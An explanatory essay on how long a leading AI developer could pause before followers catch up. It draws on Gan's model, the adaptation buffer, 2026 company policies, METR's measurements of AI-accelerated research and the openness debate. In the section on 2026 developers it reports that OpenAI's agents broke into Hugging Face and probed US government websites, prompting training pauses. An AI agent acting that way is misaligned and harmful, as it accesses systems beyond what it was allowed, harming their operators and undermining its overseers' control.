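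Gan and AI Futures Project differ on when a leader should slow down. AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when AI is most dangerous but can also help most with safety research. Its preferred rule would limit the risk each company may take, perhaps to 1 percent a month. In Gan's model, such a limit lowers the danger from 75 to 65 percent if there is no follower. With a follower racing, it raises the danger from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows down near the end and the follower catches up when the follower's own systems are most dangerous. The follower in the model never reacts to the leader, which may exaggerate the effect. Even so, a late slowdown looks much less attractive when a reckless rival is close behind.

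The leader can delay followers by giving them less to learn from. Halving the rate at which a follower learns from the leader extends the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5 months.

If the rival agrees to stop too, the 12-month limit disappears. In the model, a joint pause of two years lowers the danger to 7 percent. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a follower that cheats would need 12 months to catch up at the start, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Both sides therefore have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating as the pause goes on, and in Gan's main example they stop finding this worthwhile after about 19 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would never agree to pause at all. Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so the 19-month figure is weak evidence of how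 long a real agreement would last.

### When many others can build it

The 29 percent figure applies only if the first developer to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example by using its AI to protect everyone. If the follower's systems remain dangerous, the same 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

Bergal questioned that assumption in a 2020 essay, *AGI in a vulnerable world*. She noted that large organisations made most of the advances in machine learning, but that small teams soon repeated them with far fewer resources. She doubted that large organisations could protect their software from a determined thief, and expected them to stay fairly open because secrecy makes it harder to recruit. The vulnerable world she described would follow if individuals also got much more computing power and unsafe AI was much easier to build than safe AI.

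Restraint by one developer achieves little when many others have the same dangerous system. Suppose each group that has the system has a 5 percent chance per year of causing a disaster with it. With three groups, the yearly risk is 14 percent, and it falls to 10 percent if one of them gives up its system. With 50 groups, the risk is 92 percent whether or not one of them gives up its system.

Bergal wasn't sure how seriously to take this scenario, and the evidence since then is mixed. Small companies have stayed close behind the leaders, as she expected, but the leaders have become much more secretive.

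In 2025, Toner proposed addressing this problem by using the "adaptation buffer", the time before a new capability spreads widely, to prepare for it. The buffer's length depends on how the capability spreads. If everyone had to train their own model, a group with $100,000 would have to wait 6.3 years for a capability that first cost $100 million if the cost fell threefold a year, or 2.5 years if it fell 16-fold. If a follower publishes its model's weights, anyone who can rent the chips to run the model gets the capability as soon as the follower does, perhaps four to eight months after the leader. Four to eight months is long enough to fix many software flaws, but probably not to develop new vaccines or replace the equipment in power stations.

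A careful leader can lengthen this period by keeping its model off the market, but defenders can prepare only if they know what capability to expect. The leader has to tell them about it, or let them use the model, without giving rivals too much help.

### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor. Under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Pausing achieves less when a reckless rival is about to take the lead. But the lead has sometimes passed from one developer to another within weeks, so a developer might seldom have a significant one. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all adopted this policy while they were level, none of them would have to pause.

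In July, employees at frontier AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by AI Futures Project. More than 1,300 employees signed it, according to IFP.

OpenAI's pauses had more immediate causes. Axios reported in August that the company had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in late September, shortly after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about eight weeks later, on 18 November, but the model may have been nearly finished in September, so the release doesn't show when training resumed.

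These pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks while its rivals continue. Two weeks is about a thirteenth of a six-month lead, so the pauses don't show how long it could wait. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, says GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at the "High" level on its own scale for AI that can improve AI. OpenAI says it strengthened the model's protections against distillation, which should slow followers a little.

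In September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down to gain "an extra year or two". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to The Indian Express (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said he hoped the industry would slow down voluntarily, and he also wanted mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

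In Gan's calibration, which is generous, a single leader could gain at most about one extra year. Gaining two years would require cooperation from the main rivals, including Chinese ones, or much better protection against copying. Since then, the companies have kept releasing models, and new measurements suggest that at least one of them has sped up.

### Whether automated research makes past lags a poor guide

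METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed measurements. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its version of Epoch AI's index (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

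METR guesses that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from using AI in research, but is very unsure. It also warns that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) adds that METR gave little weight to the staff's own claim that AI made them up to 12 times as fast.

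OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. In October, its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Their success rate was 79 percent at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. On its internal version of the index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI measured for the industry since late 2024, and the two series aren't strictly comparable.

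Automated research could widen a leader's advantage if the leader keeps its best agents to itself. The speed-up at Anthropic depends partly on unreleased models it trained between July and October. Followers can't distil such a model or rent it to do their own research. Using agents heavily is also expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use would have cost a customer about $2,400 a day, or almost $900,000 a year. MiniMax's entire research compute budget for twelve months would have covered about 160 researchers at that rate, although MiniMax could use cheaper models.

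Measuring the lag in months could hide much of a leader's growing advantage. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included all developers' models. The difference may mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead, that its earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Suppose a leader now moves at 1.9 times the old speed and a follower at 1.4 times, starting with a gap equal to four months of progress at the old speed. A year later, the gap equals ten months of progress at the old speed, two and a half times as much. Yet the follower is only 5.3 months behind, because the leader covers that distance at 1.9 times the old speed.

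Automation could also help followers catch up. If a leader sells its agents, rivals can keep using them for research after the leader stops, whereas the leader's papers and leaked ideas eventually run out. In Gan's model, suppose the follower's own research speeds up from 13 to 42 percent of the leader's speed, while it learns correspondingly less from the leader. The lag stays at six months, but the time the follower needs to catch up once the leader stops falls from 12 months to 7.6. A careful leader that sees a steady lag might therefore have much less time to pause than it thinks.

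If agents let every developer run more experiments, lucky finds will become easier to repeat. Unusual insights may still depend on people for a while. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said their idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. If many companies can rent agents that make such suggestions, fewer ideas will stay unique to one team.

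thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the study and isn't confident. At present people still direct the work, so past lags are probably a fair guide to how soon rivals will match a model that is already on sale. They say much less about models that a company keeps for its own research.

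### The dispute over openness

Supporters of openness worry about a company with powerful AI that nobody else can match or examine. If methods and models spread quickly, no single developer can dominate for long, and outsiders can find mistakes. For example, most of the public evidence on chance in training runs comes from models whose weights and training data researchers could study. Supporters of secrecy reply that rapid spread also shortens how long a careful leader can pause and gives society less time to prepare. Which side is right depends partly on whether the leader or its followers are more likely to misuse their power.

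Companies can resolve part of the dispute by publishing what their systems can do but not how they made them. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that companies publish information on how far they have automated AI research, so that outside experts can study the trends. OpenAI's November figures are a step in this direction. However, such openness also helps followers somewhat, since they learn what is possible.

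AI Futures Project would require companies to use perhaps a quarter of their compute for safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. A company would then have little reason to disguise ordinary product research as safety work, because its rivals would benefit from it too. But it might keep its best methods out of the safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make that research less relevant to its strongest systems.

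METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard it is to separate information about danger from information that helps rivals. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, the removal protected its lead and any extra time the lead might allow for safety work. The removal also means outsiders have to trust the judgement of a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people.
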